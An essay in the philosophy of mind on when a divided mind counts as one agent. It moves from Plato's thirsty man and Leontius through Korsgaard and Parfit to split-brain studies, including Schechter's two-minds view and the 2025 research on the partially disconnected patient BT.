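# When a Divided Mind Counts as One Agent, and When Attitudes Can Be Attributed to It

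## Why is it a problem that an agent has parts?

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts and to which we can attribute wants, beliefs and intentions of its own. The standard example is an adult human. But a human is also made up of appetites, habits, fears and plans that often conflict, and it is not obvious how something with such parts can want or do anything as a single agent. The usual starting point is a short argument in Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, about people who are thirsty but refuse to drink.

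### The thirsty man

Socrates, who does most of the talking in the dialogue, wants to know whether we learn, get angry and feel hunger with the whole soul each time, or with a different part of it for each. ("Soul" here is close to "mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* describes it as the subject of emotions and the thing responsible for planning and practical thinking.)

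His test is conflict. If one thing seems to be doing opposites, he says, we have miscounted, and there was more than one thing there all along. Plato develops the argument between 436b and 439d, in the page numbering that modern editions share:

1. The same thing never does or undergoes opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like assent and dissent, or pulling a thing closer and pushing it away.
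3. Thirst, taken by itself, is a desire for drink. It is not a desire for good drink.
4. People who are thirsty sometimes refuse to drink.
5. So whatever in them refuses is different from whatever in them thirsts.

The argument needs step 3 to answer the objection that everybody desires what is good, so that thirst is really a desire for good drink. If that were so, a man who learned that the water was foul would stop wanting it, and there would be no conflict to explain.

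Socrates then says that the man's resistance to drinking comes from calculation and his urge to drink comes from "affections and diseases", so he names the two parts reason and appetite. (A part here is any motive, subsystem or group of attitudes that can influence behaviour somewhat independently of the rest.) He adopts step 1 as a hypothesis, without claiming to have proved it, and agrees that if it turns out false, he must give up everything he has based on it.

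The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* describes ways a soul could have opposed attitudes without having parts, consistent with Step 1 of the argument. It could have them at different times, and Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict this way, as rapid alternation. It could also have them toward different things, as when somebody wants champagne and also wants a martini. Neither explanation seems to fit the thirsty man very well, since he seems to want and refuse the same cup at the same moment, although a defender of Hobbes could fairly reply that people are poor judges of what happens in their minds from one half-second to the next.

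Step 2 is weaker than it looks. A table can't move left and right at once, but two people can push it from opposite sides without the table having to be divided. If wanting is more like a push than a movement, opposed wants don't have to belong to separate parts of the agent.

The argument may also prove too much. People are often very hungry and very tired at once, and nobody concludes that they have a hungry part and a sleepy part. *Plato's Republic*, a modern commentary from Open Book Publishers, answers that a clash of desires shows only that a person has many desires, and that the soul divides when someone declines to act on a desire because of a reason not to. This fits Plato's example well, but step 1 doesn't mention reasons, and a person can be drawn to a cake by its taste and repelled by its smell without any reasoning. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, doubts that any interpretation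 of Plato's parts can always avoid splitting them further. So the argument shows at most that the soul is divided, not how many parts it has or what sort of thing a part is.

### Leontius

In Plato's other example, Leontius is walking up from the port of Athens when he notices corpses at the place of execution. He wants to look, and the desire disgusts him. For a while he struggles and covers his head. Then the desire overpowers him and he runs up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, shouting at his eyes: "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!"

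Plato uses the story to distinguish a third part, spirit, which feels anger and sides with reason against appetite in such struggles. Here, unlike in the thirsty man's case, the forbidding side loses. Bobonich reads the story as strict *akrasia*, meaning that Leontius acts against what he judges best at that moment. Gabriela Carone disagrees and holds that powerful desires first change a person's judgement, so that he briefly thinks the act is worth doing, and does it.

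I̶n favour of his own reading,

Bobonich argues that Leontius's reason still opposes his desire to look, even as he gives in to it. His evidence is that Leontius shouts at his eyes and calls them wretched, and judging what is wretched or happy belongs to reason. I think the text favours Bobonich, though Plato never says outright what Leontius's reason is doing.

 

Either way, Leontius is angry at one of his own wishes. Plato says that people in this condition are angry "with that within which masters" them, as if the wish belonged to somebody else.

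### Who refuses?

Plato's argument identifies one thing that thirsts and another that refuses to drink, but it doesn't identify a man who does both, and on a strict reading it rules him out. Socrates considers a man who stands still while moving his hands and head, and says we shouldn't describe the same man as at rest and in motion, because one part of him is at rest and another part moves. Similarly, he says we shouldn't describe an archer's hands as both pushing the bow away and drawing it in, because one hand pushes and the other draws. If we correct the description of the thirsty man in the same way, we should say that appetite wants to drink and reason refuses, which attributes neither attitude to the man himself.

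If the thirsty man who refuses to drink is his reason, then he refuses, but the thirst is no longer his, which is odd, since he is the one with the dry throat. If reason is only one part of him, then something in him has refused, and it is unclear that he has done anything. The natural reply, that the man refuses *by means of* his reason, much as an archer shoots by means of two hands, seems right but incomplete. He also wants to drink by means of his appetite, and Leontius looks at the corpses by means of his, so we still need to know what makes these parts' actions and desires those of one man.

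Plato himself switches between the options. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that one sentence about anger shifts from the spirited part to the man and back. Bobonich observes that Plato commonly lets the reasoning part count as the person, so when desire overpowers "Leontius", it is overpowering reason (with spirit). Yet Plato also treats each human being as having one soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reason, spirit and appetite make up a single source of the person's life, and we hold the person responsible for what any of them does. The entry calls this an "unearned unity", in contrast to the harmony that Plato thinks a well-ruled soul achieves. It says that what explains the unearned unity is an open question.

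A worse possibility is that nobody refuses. Bobonich thinks that Plato's description of the thirsty man suggests that the strongest desire always prevails. If so, he says, the person's agency seems much reduced, because her choices and decisions do nothing to determine the outcome. Treating reason as a controlling part, one that settles which of the other parts' promptings become action, does not restore her agency if reason prevails only when its desire happens to be the strongest. Calling reason the controller would then mean only that its desire prevailed.

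### What an agent does, and what goes on in it

An attitude is a mental state directed at something, such as a belief that the water is foul, a desire for the water, or an intention to leave it alone. An intention is the attitude that settles what to do. The thirsty man desires to drink but does not intend to. Some philosophers have tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports that most philosophers of action now reject the reduction, because intentions play a distinct role in planning and in starting and guiding action.

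An attribution is the claim that an attitude or action belongs to an agent, and not merely to a part of it. Attributing an action is different from attributing an intention to do it. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has alerted the burglar, even if they didn't intend to. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers have relied so heavily on intentional human action as their model that they find it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. This is a good reason to define an agent broadly, as something that acts.

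The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the question of what it is for an agent to act its best-known form in 1978. He wrote that the problem of action is to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* present this alongside the philosopher Donald Davidson's answer that the mark of an action is intention, and Frankfurt's objection that spiders act too.

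Frankfurt went on to restate his contrast as one between the movements an agent makes and those that occur without his making them. *On Action and Integration* (2025) argues that he had run two contrasts together:

- *The whole against its parts.* My bone marrow produces blood cells and my neurons fire, but I don't do either of these things. I am inactive with respect to them.
- *Doing against undergoing.* A drop of acid burns my skin, or someone pushes me. Here something acts on me, and I am passive.

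Inactivity is the absence of activity, while passivity is being acted on. The thirsty man's problem is mostly about the contrast between activity and inactivity, since nobody has pushed him. We want to know whether his refusal is something he does or something that goes on in him, like the work of his bone marrow, and we can ask the same about his thirst.

The British philosopher John Hyman answers in terms of integration, the degree to which parts share information, adjust to each other and jointly guide behaviour. On his account, an action belongs to a human being as a whole only when it results from the integrated working of the cognitive and motor systems. The account doesn't require any single part to represent the whole agent, and it covers actions without intention, such as ducking a blow or talking in one's sleep. It would presumably count both of Leontius's actions as his own, covering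 his head and running to the corpses.

This account does less well with the thirsty man, whose refusal may involve no movement at all. *On Action and Integration* raises the same difficulty for mental actions in general, such as doing sums in one's head, which need not come from the motor system. The paper instead defines the right kind of integration by the role of executive functions, the processes that, among other things, keep a goal in mind and hold back impulses. This fits the man's holding back from the cup, but it again gives one system a special role, which revives the question of whether unity requires something in control.

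### Three kinds of unity and two questions

Unity of agency is the condition in which a psychology acts as one agent. It is easily confused with unity of consciousness and identity over time. Unity of consciousness concerns which experiences occur together in one mind at a given time. In *Unity and Objectivity*, Hurley (1994) gives the example of a speaker who sees a listener's face and hears her own voice. Those two experiences occur together, but the speaker's seeing and the listener's hearing do not. Identity over time means being the same person now as last year. Hurley distinguishes this from unity of consciousness, and points out that even Derek Parfit, a well-known sceptic about personal identity, took the unity of consciousness at a given time for granted.

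The thirsty man shows why unity of agency needs to be treated separately from unity of consciousness and personal identity. His thirst and his reason for refusing are presumably both present to one consciousness, which is why the situation is uncomfortable. He is also the same person who was thirsty an hour ago. We can't tell from either fact who refuses. Two people can also act together without sharing a consciousness, as when they carry a sofa downstairs on a single plan. And someone who saves money all week and gambles it away every Saturday remains one person, though we may well wonder how far they are a single agent.

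Divided minds also raise two separate questions: how many agents there are, and whose attitude a given attitude is. Almost everyone would count one agent in Leontius's case, but that doesn't settle whether the wish to look is really his or merely something in him that he has to put up with. Frankfurt tried to explain this difference in a 1971 article by what a person identifies with. Someone who counted reason and appetite as separate agents could easily attribute the wish to appetite, but would then have to explain what the name "Leontius" refers to.

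### What makes an attribution true?

On one account of what it is to want something, the man at the cup wants to drink if he is in an internal state with the right causal role: lack of water causes it, it combines with his beliefs about where the water is, and it moves him to drink unless something else interferes. Most defenders of the standard causal theory of action, on which an intentional action is one that the agent's attitudes cause in the right way, hold a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it is appropriate to attribute an attitude to an agent only if the agent has the right internal states with the right contents.

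The rival account is interpretationism, the view that an agent has the attitudes which the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett ties the matter to prediction: it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Davidson started from the position of someone trying to understand a stranger's speech from scratch, who can make no progress without assuming that the stranger is mostly consistent. (Davidson has a foot in both camps. He is also the main source of the causal theory, and he thought both that attitudes cause actions and that rational interpretation settles which attitudes a person has.)

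The first account easily explains conflict. The thirsty man has two states with opposed effects, and one blocks the other. But the account doesn't determine whose states they are, because a state somewhere in the man can play the causal role of a want whether the want is his or only his appetite's.

An interpreter has a harder time with the thirsty man because she can rely only on his behaviour, and standing in front of water without drinking suggests that he doesn't want any. To find the thirst she needs more evidence: he keeps glancing at the cup, says his throat is dry, and drinks at once when the doctor allows it. She can then say coherently that he wants to drink but wants even more to stay well, so a plain refusal does not refute interpretationism. But her interpretation turns a struggle into a ranking of desires. If Plato is right that the thirst keeps pulling regardless of what reason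 has decided, the ranking leaves out the conflict that interested Plato.

Suppose the man now pushes the cup away, announces that he has decided, takes the cup back, and pushes it away again, all without learning anything new about the water. No stable ranking of his preferences explains all of these acts, though each makes sense alone. The interpreter could dismiss some of them as slips, though it is hard to see which. She could say that he keeps changing his mind, as Hobbes would, or that there is no fact about what he wants most. Or she could do nearly what Plato did and interpret him as two subjects, one that wants the drink and one that forbids it, each reasonable by its own standards.

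An interpretationist may correctly reply that believers in inner states also have to infer desires from the same wavering, since nobody sees a desire directly. But if attitudes are inner states, an irrational combination of them is just a fact about the man, which we may or may not discover. The interpretationist holds that rational interpretation is what makes attributions true, so if no interpretation is best, there is nothing further to discover. In choosing her evidence, she has also assumed that everything one body does is the behaviour of a single candidate agent, before asking whether there is only one.

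## Does having one body make a divided mind one agent?

The thirsty man may be divided, but he has only one body, and eventually it must either drink or walk away. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard based her account of what makes someone one agent on this fact. She was replying to Parfit, who had argued that nothing deep makes anyone the same person from one year to the next.

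According to Parfit, there are only psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and these can weaken. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) retells Parfit's best-known thought experiment, in which a machine scans a traveller and builds an exact replica elsewhere out of new matter. If the machine leaves the original alive, two people have the traveller's memories and plans, and they can't both be the traveller. Parfit concluded that the connections matter and identity doesn't, and that someone with weak connections to her distant future may reasonably care less about it.

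Korsgaard accepts Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument, but asks a prior question: what makes you one person right now? You may be reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty, and you also have ambitions, loves and vices that you aren't thinking about. If no inner self unites these over a lifetime, none unites them at a single moment either.

### One body and one choice

Part of Korsgaard's answer is that you are one person at any given time "because you must act, and you have only one body ...". Suppose that the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to your limbs without trying to settle the matter. The two sides of your body would then attempt different things, and neither half of the brain would get what it was after, so the halves have to come to a decision somehow. As an example of such a conflict, Korsgaard cites a man with a divided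 brain who reached for his wife with one arm to hug her and tried to shove her off with the other.

The need to move one body can't be the whole answer, because it explains why a conflict has to end but doesn't make the outcome anyone's choice. Two dogs on one lead also have to end up going the same way, and the stronger dog can settle it by pulling. Bobonich had this worry about the thirsty man, that if the strongest desire always prevails, the man's own choosing has no effect on what he does.

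Korsgaard therefore adds that even if the strongest desire in fact wins every time, nobody who is making up her mind can think of her choice that way, because she would then simply wait to see which desire won. She has to regard herself as something over and above her desires, which chooses among them for reasons. The strength of a desire can be one of these reasons. The man at the cup might decide that he is so thirsty that he had better drink, even if the water is a little foul. He has then treated the strength of his thirst as a reason to drink, rather than being overpowered by it. Anyone who chooses in this way relies on some principle or way of choosing that she takes to be her own, and Korsgaard holds that relying on it unifies her.

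### Why she calls the unity practical

None of this requires a separate chooser inside the person. Following Kant, Korsgaard distinguishes a theoretical and a practical standpoint on ourselves. From the theoretical standpoint, we explain and predict a person's behaviour as we would any other natural object's. From the practical standpoint, which we occupy whenever we decide what to do, we originate our actions. The unity of agency belongs to the practical standpoint. On this view, a complete list of the events in your brain need not include your unity, but you could not use the list to decide anything without treating yourself as one agent.

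She also thinks metaphysical facts don't settle what we have reason to do. Suppose a philosopher proves that the old woman who will one day live in your house is you. You still have to decide how much weight to give her comfort in your plans.

For Korsgaard, the human body's importance depends on circumstances. The body is the basic agent because, with present technology, we act with it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whom a machine rebuilds from new matter every year after they turn thirty. Korsgaard would count each series of rebuilt bodies as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. She also accepts that people who need to act together can become a single agent for that purpose, as two people do while they carry a sofa downstairs. Citizens become a state in much the same way, by adopting a way of making decisions.

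She treats consciousness the same way. Looking, listening, thinking and moving are activities, and a person's consciousness is unified if she can coordinate them. This makes the unity of consciousness a case of the unity of agency, a stronger claim than the argument about the body supports. The thirsty man seems to be conscious of his dry throat and his reason for refusing together, whether or not he manages to coordinate anything.

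### Plans

So far, the argument explains only unity at a moment. Over several decades, one body could still house a series of agents, each unified during its own time. Korsgaard extends the argument by pointing to what people choose. Careers, friendships and bringing up children take years, and even exercising for one's health makes sense only for someone who expects to be around later. She concludes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that we lead one life because each of us is one person.

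She argues that your present self needs no separate reason to cooperate with your later selves, because being who you are now already involves identifying with them. Any action takes you a little way into the future, and if you are choosing as someone who is training to be a doctor, you have to think of the future doctor as yourself. The man from earlier who saves money all week and gambles it away on Saturday would fail by this standard, because his weekday plan depends on his cooperating on Saturday, and he doesn't.

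On Korsgaard's account, whether someone remains herself through a change of character also depends on who initiated the change. Someone who decides to become braver and takes a drug to overcome her cowardice remains herself, even if the change is drastic. If a surgeon makes the same change without consulting her, Korsgaard thinks the continuity that matters is broken. Parfit held that the cause of a psychological connection makes no difference. Korsgaard agrees that the method makes no difference, so surgery can preserve continuity as well as practice can, but she thinks it matters who chose to use it.

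### Needing unity and having it

Anomaly directs most of his criticism at the part about plans. He reconstructs it as a short argument:

1. To have long-term relationships and pursue projects, we must have an identity that spans a significant stretch of time.
2. We do have such relationships and pursue such projects.
3. So we must have an identity that spans a significant stretch of time.

The problem is that "significant stretch" doesn't specify a length. A project can take three weeks, and a good friendship can last a summer. If stretches this short count, the premises are true, but the conclusion is only that we are unified over weeks or months, which Parfit never denied. If the phrase means a lifetime, the first premise is false. Some people do have plans that cover most of a life, and Korsgaard could say that they are unified to that extent. This seems right, but it makes unity over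 time a matter of degree that varies from person to person, and she wanted a stronger conclusion.

A more general objection is that we may be mistaken in thinking of ourselves as unified, even if we can't avoid thinking this way. Anomaly first raises this objection against the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who defends a similar position, and then extends it to Korsgaard's comparison with free will. If causes outside our control fully determine our choices, feeling free while we deliberate doesn't make us free. Likewise, if we have no unified self, needing to deliberate as though we had one doesn't create one.

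Anomaly also thinks that the two standpoints lead to contradictions. From the practical standpoint, Picasso at seventy-five is the same person as Picasso at twenty-five, but from the theoretical standpoint he may not be. Korsgaard could say that each claim is true relative to its standpoint, but then nobody can say what Picasso is really like. Or she could say that practical reasons for a belief differ from evidence for it. The mother of an accused man may have good reason not to believe the evidence against him, because believing it would be unbearable. But Anomaly points out that if belief in one's own unity is like the mother's belief, it gives us at most a reason to ignore Parfit when we make decisions, not a reason to think he is wrong. Anomaly adds that deliberation depends on theoretical beliefs anyway. You can't decide which train to take to Brooklyn without relying on facts about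 where the trains go, and facts about what you are might matter to a decision in the same way.

Anomaly discusses unity over time, but the same gap between needing unity and having it exists at a single moment. If the conflict between a man's motives must be settled before he can act, it follows that it should be settled, but not that it has been.

Korsgaard anticipated the charge of illusion in a footnote, replying that whoever makes it assumes that the theoretical standpoint has the last word, which is the point in dispute. That reply alone produces a stalemate, but the rest of her article contains a better one. The objection rests on the assumption that unity either already exists or doesn't, and that our need for it is meant to be evidence that it does. On her view, the parts create the unity by settling conflicts in a way that the person can regard as her own choosing. Similarly, two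 companies don't have a contract just because they need one, but once they have agreed on terms and are keeping to them, it would be odd to ask whether the contract is an illusion.

I think the reply works, but it also implies that a mind can fail to be unified, just as companies sometimes fail to agree. If a psychology has to achieve unity, a particular psychology may not have done so, and we have to look at how its parts actually settle what to do. The obvious cases to examine are people whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Their hemispheres still have to act with one body, but have lost the main channel through which they could coordinate.

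### The operation

The corpus callosum is a thick band of more than a hundred million nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, writes that long before anyone cut it, thinkers wondered what would happen if someone did. Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century psychologist, predicted that the soul would become two, as a worm does when it is cut. William McDougall, a British psychologist, believed that the soul would stay one and offered to have his own corpus callosum cut if he ever became incurably ill, but nobody accepted the offer.

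Surgeons eventually cut the band to treat epilepsy. A seizure often starts in one hemisphere and spreads to the other, and cutting the connection can stop it spreading. When the surgeon William van Wagenen tried this around 1940, tests of his patients found so little that one neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. It later seemed likely that van Wagenen hadn't cut all of it. The testers also didn't know what to look for.

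In 1962, a psychologist gave a patient named Bill Jenkins coloured blocks to arrange into a pattern. Using both hands, as the test required, Jenkins pushed the blocks about to little effect and scored zero. Two researchers in the room then asked him to try with his left hand alone, and he did well. The psychologist objected that the patient was supposed to use both hands. He was testing Jenkins, while the other two were trying to test Jenkins's right hemisphere, which largely controls the left hand.

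The episode fits Korsgaard's imagined case of conflicting orders. The man did worse when he could use both hands than when he could use only one, presumably because the hands were working against each other.

Some surgeons cut only the corpus callosum, an operation called callosotomy, and others also cut smaller bridges between the hemispheres. Schechter uses "split-brain" for both, provided the corpus callosum is completely severed. In the first weeks after surgery, a patient may be unable to speak, or may complain that her left hand won't do what she wants. Most of these problems pass. Some patients still have occasional trouble with the left hand, but they generally say they are well, and their families agree.

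### What the hands and the voice report

The experiments depend on how each hemisphere is connected to the body. Each hemisphere receives fine touch from the opposite hand and has most of the control over that hand. The right hemisphere receives visual information from the left of the point you are looking at, and the left hemisphere receives it from the right. In most people only the left hemisphere produces speech. If your corpus callosum is intact, these details hardly matter, because the hemispheres share what they receive. In a split-brain patient, most of the information stays in the hemisphere that received it.

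Schechter describes an experiment that Roger Sperry reported in 1968. The patient looks at a mark in the middle of a screen. The experimenter briefly shows a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right, then asks the patient what he saw. The patient says he saw a question mark, and nothing on the left. The experimenter has him close his eyes, puts a pencil in his left hand, and asks him to draw what he saw. He draws a dollar sign. While his eyes are still shut, the experimenter asks what he has just drawn, and he says without hesitation that it was the question mark. He then opens his eyes and corrects himself.

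Touch gives similar results. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez 2025), Michael Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives the example of a patient holding a comb he can't see. If the comb is in his right hand, he names it. If it is in his left hand, he can't name it, but he combs his hair when asked to use whatever he is holding.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who played a guessing game with himself. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left. He said a number, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next one should be higher or lower, until he said the right one. This looks very much like two players, but the review also offers another reading, in which one person knows the digit, can't get the word out, and uses the game to help himself find it.

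Experimenters have to guard against such help, which they call cross-cueing. If the right hemisphere receives the word "cat", the patient may use a left finger to trace the letters on the back of his right hand, where the left hemisphere can feel them. In Korsgaard's simpler example, one hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, and the other feels the tug and ends up looking as well. She takes this to show that coordination needs communication but no common inner subject. She also notes that the patients learn new ways of coordinating and seem normally unified in daily life.

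The dollar-sign experiment, however, counts against her other point, the assumption that two sets of orders to one body would leave both hemispheres ineffectual. In Sperry's experiment, the patient's hand draws one thing while his voice reports another, and neither interferes with the other. A single body can act on two intentions at once, using different parts for each. The conflict has to be resolved only when both intentions need the same limb, or when they need different limbs to cooperate, as with Jenkins's blocks.

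### Two agents in one person

We can describe what happened with the dollar sign in two ways. The uncontroversial description is that information about the sign reached the right hemisphere and made the left hand move, but never reached the regions that control speech. The other is that the right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and drew it, and the left hemisphere was surprised. Schechter broadly thinks we should take this second description literally.

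She sets the problem up as three claims that can't all be true:

- A split-brain subject has two minds.
- A split-brain subject is one person.
- Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers have kept the third claim and dismissed one of the others as an illusion. Schechter keeps the first two and treats this rare group of people as an exception to the third.

Schechter bases her case for two minds on which mental states work together. The patient's right hemisphere received the dollar sign and formed an intention to draw it, and these states combined in the usual way to produce a sensible action. In the left hemisphere, the sight of the question mark combined with an understanding of the experimenter's question to produce a sensible answer. But the left hemisphere lacked access to the intention behind the drawing, so the patient misreported what his own hand had just done. Schechter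 concludes that there are two intentional agents here, which she calls R and L after their hemispheres.

The obvious difficulty is that R and L constantly affect each other. Her answer depends on whether the states of one interact with those of the other directly or only indirectly. If you remember that it is raining and you want to stay dry, the memory and the wish combine directly, and you pick up an umbrella. Someone else's memory of the rain can also lead you to pick one up, but only if they tell you about it or you see them take theirs. Cross-cueing is indirect in the same way. R moves the eyes or a finger, and L learns something by seeing or feeling the movement.

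This lets Schechter explain why the patients seem so normal. Much of their coordination arises after R and L have formed their intentions, through the body they share. She allows that motor control is unitary at some level, so responses from the two hemispheres can compete, and one can give way, after each hemisphere has formed an intention. Similarly, a car with a second brake pedal for a driving instructor slows smoothly whether the learner, the instructor or both of them brake, so the smooth ride doesn't show that there is only one driver.

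Korsgaard and Schechter therefore agree about most of the facts. Korsgaard thinks that parts that manage to coordinate one body's actions thereby form one agent, however the coordination comes about. Schechter thinks it matters a great deal whether the coordination happens before or after the intentions are formed. Schechter seems right about this, because Korsgaard's own second point was that an agent chooses among desires for reasons, instead of waiting to see which is strongest. If R and L each form an intention and the motor system acts on only one, that is much more like the dogs on the lead than like choosing for reasons.

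Still, Schechter doesn't think that the patient's head contains two people. R and L can each think "I" thoughts, but neither can distinguish itself from the other in those thoughts or recognise the other as somebody else. She holds that they therefore lack a kind of self-consciousness that being a person requires. On her view, they are parts of one person and operate as a single agent in dealings with other people. She can therefore say that R and L are two agents, each forming its own intentions, and that the person they belong to is also an agent, the one we talk to and hold to promises.

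She says with some confidence that this is true of four patients, known by the initials P.S., V.P., J.W. and L.B., and most likely true of a fifth, C.K. She thinks it is probably false of another, N.G., whose hemispheres have always seemed less independent. One clear case would be enough, since she wants to show that one person can have more than one mind.

### Could there be one mind with divided perception?

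In 2017 the Dutch psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that splitting the brain divides perception but leaves consciousness whole. De Haan and colleagues review the dispute in a paper that, unusually, Pinto co-wrote with Schechter and several of his other critics.

Some of the evidence against the classical picture concerns location. Split-brain patients can report, aloud or with either hand, that a light flashed and where it was, wherever it appeared in the visual field. On the classical picture, they shouldn't be able to report a flash on the left aloud. When patients in the early experiments said they saw "nothing" there, the review suggests, they may have meant that they couldn't tell what it was. Patients can also judge whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet, and whether two dots flashed one after the other seem to move. But most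 can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

Pinto's team also varied how their patient responded. He matched pictures better on the left and matched pictures to words better on the right, so his perception clearly differed between the two sides. Yet answering with the left hand, the right hand or his voice made no difference. If L alone controlled the voice and right hand, and R controlled the left hand, the way he answered should have made a large difference.

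de Haan and colleagues state two explanations that fit. There may be two agents who synchronise what they do. Or there may be one agent who controls the whole body but whose perceptions don't fit together, as when you watch a film with the sound out of step. The replies to Pinto offered ways in which the responses could be unified without a single mind behind them. Michael Corballis and colleagues pointed to connections deep in the brain that surgeons leave intact. Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga argued for cross-cueing, since patients have had years to learn tiny movements of the eyes or face that tell one hemisphere what the other has received. It is also possible that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.

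How information passes between R and L matters for counting agents. A connection deep in the brain might let R's perceptions reach L directly, which would give us less reason to count R and L as two agents. An eye movement that L picks up is more like a message from one agent to another. The signatories agreed that the evidence couldn't yet settle whether consciousness is split, and that the answer might be between yes and no.

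They also define split consciousness as each hemisphere housing "an independent conscious agent", which conflates having two streams of experience with being two agents. A patient might have two streams of experience that both feed into one process of deciding what to do, or one stream of experience and two sets of intentions, as Leontius perhaps did on his way up from the port. Pinto's finding about responses is more relevant to how the body is controlled than to how many streams there are.

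### What a centimetre of fibres can do

Until recently almost everything known about split brains came from patients who had their operations decades ago. Two papers from 2025 describe a new group of adults, including one notable patient, BT. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, as Miller explains in Fernandez's report. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the very back, in a region called the splenium.

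*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares BT with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. On the usual map of the corpus callosum, the fibres at the back carry visual information and those further forward carry touch and other information. The researchers therefore expected BT to do well at visual tasks and badly at the rest. Each of their simple bedside tests had one version that a single hemisphere could manage alone and another that needed both. In the touch test, for example, the experimenter touched a spot on a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate either that spot or the matching spot on the other hand.

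| Task (correct answers out of attempts) | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say how many fingers are shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no data |
| Say how many fingers are shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no data |
| Indicate the spot touched, same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Indicate the matching spot, other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
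| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Make a gesture on spoken command, right hand | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Make a gesture on spoken command, left hand | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |

BT did well on every task, including those involving touch. The other three did well when a task needed only one hemisphere, but mostly badly when it needed both. The most striking case is TJ, who said she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand. The experimenter stopped after one attempt to avoid upsetting her. Yet she could use that hand to show, without error, where it had been touched. She could also use it to copy all nine gestures she saw, but made only four of twelve on spoken command.

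The numbers are small, and some deserve less weight than others. NR named three out of five objects in the left hand and counts as disconnected, while BT named four out of five and counts as integrated. NR also made block patterns perfectly with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. The touch test is much more convincing, because BT got ten out of ten across hands while TJ got four out of thirty.

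Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), used resting-state fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain while a person lies in a scanner without a task, to measure how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that the team compared 100 healthy adults with six patients, four with complete cuts of the corpus callosum and two with partial ones. One of the partial patients had kept about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum, and the other, BT, had kept about 10 per cent. Coordination between the hemispheres had largely broken down in the four patients with complete cuts. In both partial patients it looked close to normal, and neither showed any disconnection in behaviour.

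BT is in both papers, so together they describe one person with a nearly complete cut, studied in two ways. The researchers don't know why he did so well. Earlier patients with only the splenium left showed some losses when tested within six months of surgery, but BT was first tested almost six years after his. His brain may have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres in that time. He may also never have had those losses, since nobody tested him earlier. The patients with complete cuts had also had less time to recover than BT, from six months for NR to 34 months for TJ.

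Bekir and colleagues present their results as evidence against Pinto. They found no sign that the patients with complete cuts had unified control of their responses, and they note that all four patients still had the deep brain connections that are supposed to explain such unity. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, they report that simulated cuts to healthy brains also suggest these connections can't sustain widespread coordination alone.

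This looks like a good reply for touch, since the patients couldn't use one hand to indicate where the other had been touched. It isn't yet a good reply for vision, because the patients answered the visual questions only aloud, and Pinto claimed that answering with a different hand or with the voice makes no difference. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should include answers with the left hand.

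### Integration and the number of agents

Each of Bekir and colleagues' four patients had one body to act with, but their integration varied with whether any of the corpus callosum was left. So sharing a body is not enough to produce the kind of integration these tests measure, even in patients who have had nearly three years to practise.

The tests measure whether information that arrives on one side can guide a response on the other. Failing them doesn't by itself make someone two agents. A man with a numb left hand can't name what it holds either, but he is still one agent. TJ's left hand wasn't numb. She said she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in it, but in a separate test the same hand accurately located touches on itself. Touch on that side could apparently guide the hand but not her speech, which is some evidence of two streams of control. But nobody gave her hemispheres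 different goals or asked either of them to plan anything, and it is hard to count agents without knowing how many sets of intentions there are.

Miller goes further in Fernandez's report and suggests that BT may be direct evidence that a unified conscious experience needs only a critical section at the back of the brain. The data don't support this much, because the researchers define functional unity as the absence of disconnection in tests like those above. They didn't measure whether BT's experience was unified, though there is no particular reason to doubt that it was. The scans also need careful interpretation. In another abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the team say that some sensory and motor networks still looked integrated in patients with complete cuts, although the patients' behaviour showed disconnection. Activity in the two hemispheres can evidently rise and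 fall together without one hemisphere having access to the other's information.

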